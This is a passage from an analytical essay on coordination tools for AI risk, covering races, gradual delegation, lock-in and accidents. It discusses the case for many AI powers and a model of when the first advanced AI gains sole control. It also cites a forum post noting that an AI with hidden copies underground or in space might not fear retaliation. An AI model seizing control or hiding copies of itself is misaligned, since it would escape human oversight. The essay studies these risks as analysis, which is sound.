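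Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, accepts several other limits. His system needs a state, because a court has to enforce payment if the truck's owner refuses. People also have to decide who starts with which rights, because a poor family may accept $6 for fumes that a rich one would refuse at any price. He thinks a state must forbid some things outright, since nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a deadly virus. A state's own promises are harder to enforce because no higher authority can hold it to them. He suggests that AI could make official corruption and broken promises easier to see.

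The agents could also speed up gradual delegation. Obadia (2026), in a program thesis for the British research agency ARIA, envisions them as faithful representatives that negotiate and verify for people. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists, notes that users trade decision quality against effort saved. A person might be happy to let an agent settle a parking dispute. Krier goes much further, suggesting that agents could continuously take part in politics for their owners. Citizens might then get policies closer to their present wishes but have less practice in working out what those wishes should be.

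### Paying for defenses

Some protection is missing because nobody has a reason to pay for it. The volunteers who maintain free software, for example, can't charge the millions of people who would benefit from a repair. Buterin favors public funding for such work, but does not want a central committee to choose the projects. He has promoted quadratic funding, which gives more weight to wide support than to a rich donor. It sets a project's funding by adding up the square roots of people's donations and squaring the total. A project that gets $1 each from a hundred people can receive $10,000, whereas one that gets $100 from a single person receives only $100. A common fund provides the money beyond the donations.

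He concedes that this can become a popularity contest and neglect obscure software that everything else depends on. His newer proposal, deep funding, asks jurors to compare two projects at a time and say which contributed more to a third. AI models then make the millions of comparisons that the jurors don't have time for, and the system gives the most weight to the models whose answers best match the jurors'.

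Neither method deals with a project whose effects are uncertain. Nielsen's examples include a missile shield, which protects a country but might also make it more willing to strike first. Public money would do the most good if spent on repairs and backups that few people could misuse, but this spending would not change the incentives to race unless some of it paid for verification.

### The case for many powers

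Some writers think that a world of many powers would be safer than one with a central authority, even if the powers coordinate badly. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that people have thought too little about the dangers of central control. These include lock-in, abuse of power, and the risk that rivals attack first because they fear a single authority is about to take over. The essay also admits that a world of many powers could suffer from the spread of dangerous weapons, repeated attempts to seize control, and situations in which everyone acts in their own interest and ends up worse off.

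Strong defenses change this comparison a good deal. They strengthen the case for many powers by making weapons and attempted takeovers less dangerous. They also make an attack on a would-be world authority less likely to succeed. But they don't remove the traps, which are the main reason people want such an authority.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that people would fare better if many AIs shared power than if one took control. Suppose each advanced AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If one AI takes control, people have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If hundreds share power, about a tenth of them will share human values, and people could form coalitions with them. This is a good argument if each AI's values are independent of the others'. But if the AIs all descend from two or three models, hundreds may share the same flaw. The two philosophers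 also accept that people could become casualties of long wars between AIs, though a defense-dominant world would have fewer such wars.

A world of many powers lasts only while attacking stays unattractive. In their model, the first advanced AI gains sole control if

attack time < lag + defense time,

where the lag is how far behind its closest rival is. If the rival is three months behind and needs two months to prepare its defenses, the leader wins if it can plan and carry out an attack in less than five months. Strong defenses help by making attacks slower to prepare, and a close race helps by reducing the lag. The same closeness makes developers more likely to cut corners, so a world that is safer from takeover may be more exposed to accidents.

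*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025), a short online forum post, doubts that defenders would keep their advantage while AI improved rapidly, because a small lead in intelligence could give a very large advantage in attack. It adds that countries have often relied more on the threat of retaliation than on real protection, and that an AI with hidden copies of itself underground or in space might not fear retaliation. It also questions whether people will keep choosing defensive technology after its first supporters die, unless those people have an incentive to do so. These doubts are mostly about whether a defended world can last, but even if it does, its members still have to solve their shared problems.

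### The four risks

No tool helps equally with every risk.

| Tool | Races | Gradual delegation | Lock-in | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrom's conditions | Suit a few developers who can check one another | Suit professions that want to keep their skills | Members can revise the rules, but outsiders can't | Suit companies that share reports of near misses |
| Liability | Makes it expensive to cut corners | Satisfied customers don't sue | People in the future can't sue | Works if victims can prove the cause and the company can pay |
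| Trade penalties | Work if leading countries need one another's goods | Inspectors can't see who made a decision | Can put pressure on a cruel government | Can keep unsafe products out |
| Bargaining by AI | Makes deals and checks cheaper | May increase delegation | May favor whoever starts out rich | Can pay for variety |
| Public funding | Can pay for verification | Can pay to keep human skills alive | Does little | Pays for repairs and backups |

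Rivals have the best chance of limiting themselves in races, because there are few of them and a disaster would hurt them all. For their restraint to last, they must be able to detect violations quickly, and the winner must not be able to keep the prize forever. No treaty can guarantee the second condition, and without it even a well-monitored agreement could collapse once one developer thinks it can win.

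Companies can sometimes stop gradual delegation by themselves too. In the version of the freight example where the companies bore all the damage, each gained $7 million a year by dropping its reviewers alone and lost $20 million a year if all ten did it. If the others will drop theirs once they find out, a company does better to keep its reviewers as long as

δᵀ ≥ 7/27 ≈ 0.26.

If cheating is detected within a year, a company has to value next year only about a quarter as much as this one for the threat of punishment to keep it from dropping its reviewers. That condition is easy to meet, and no government has to enforce the arrangement. But the threat stops working once most of the damage falls on the public, because all ten companies are then better off without reviewers. It also fails if each company sincerely believes that its AI no longer needs checking, because no company is then cheating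 and the others have nothing to detect or punish.

Accidents are easiest to handle when they are small and frequent, because companies can share what they learn, courts can award damages, and insurers can charge careless customers more. A disaster that destroys the company responsible or kills the victims leaves nobody to pay damages or nobody to collect them. Rivals also can't punish a company's mistake in later dealings if the disaster prevents any from taking place.

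Lock-in is the hardest of the four risks for these tools to address. The people it would harm most may not be born yet, so they can't bargain, sue or retaliate. The repeated game can also sustain bad agreements. Ten dictators who promised to send back one another's refugees would have the same reasons to keep their word as ten countries that promised to slow down AI. If strong defenses kept all the dictators in power, they could expect to keep dealing with one another for a very long time.
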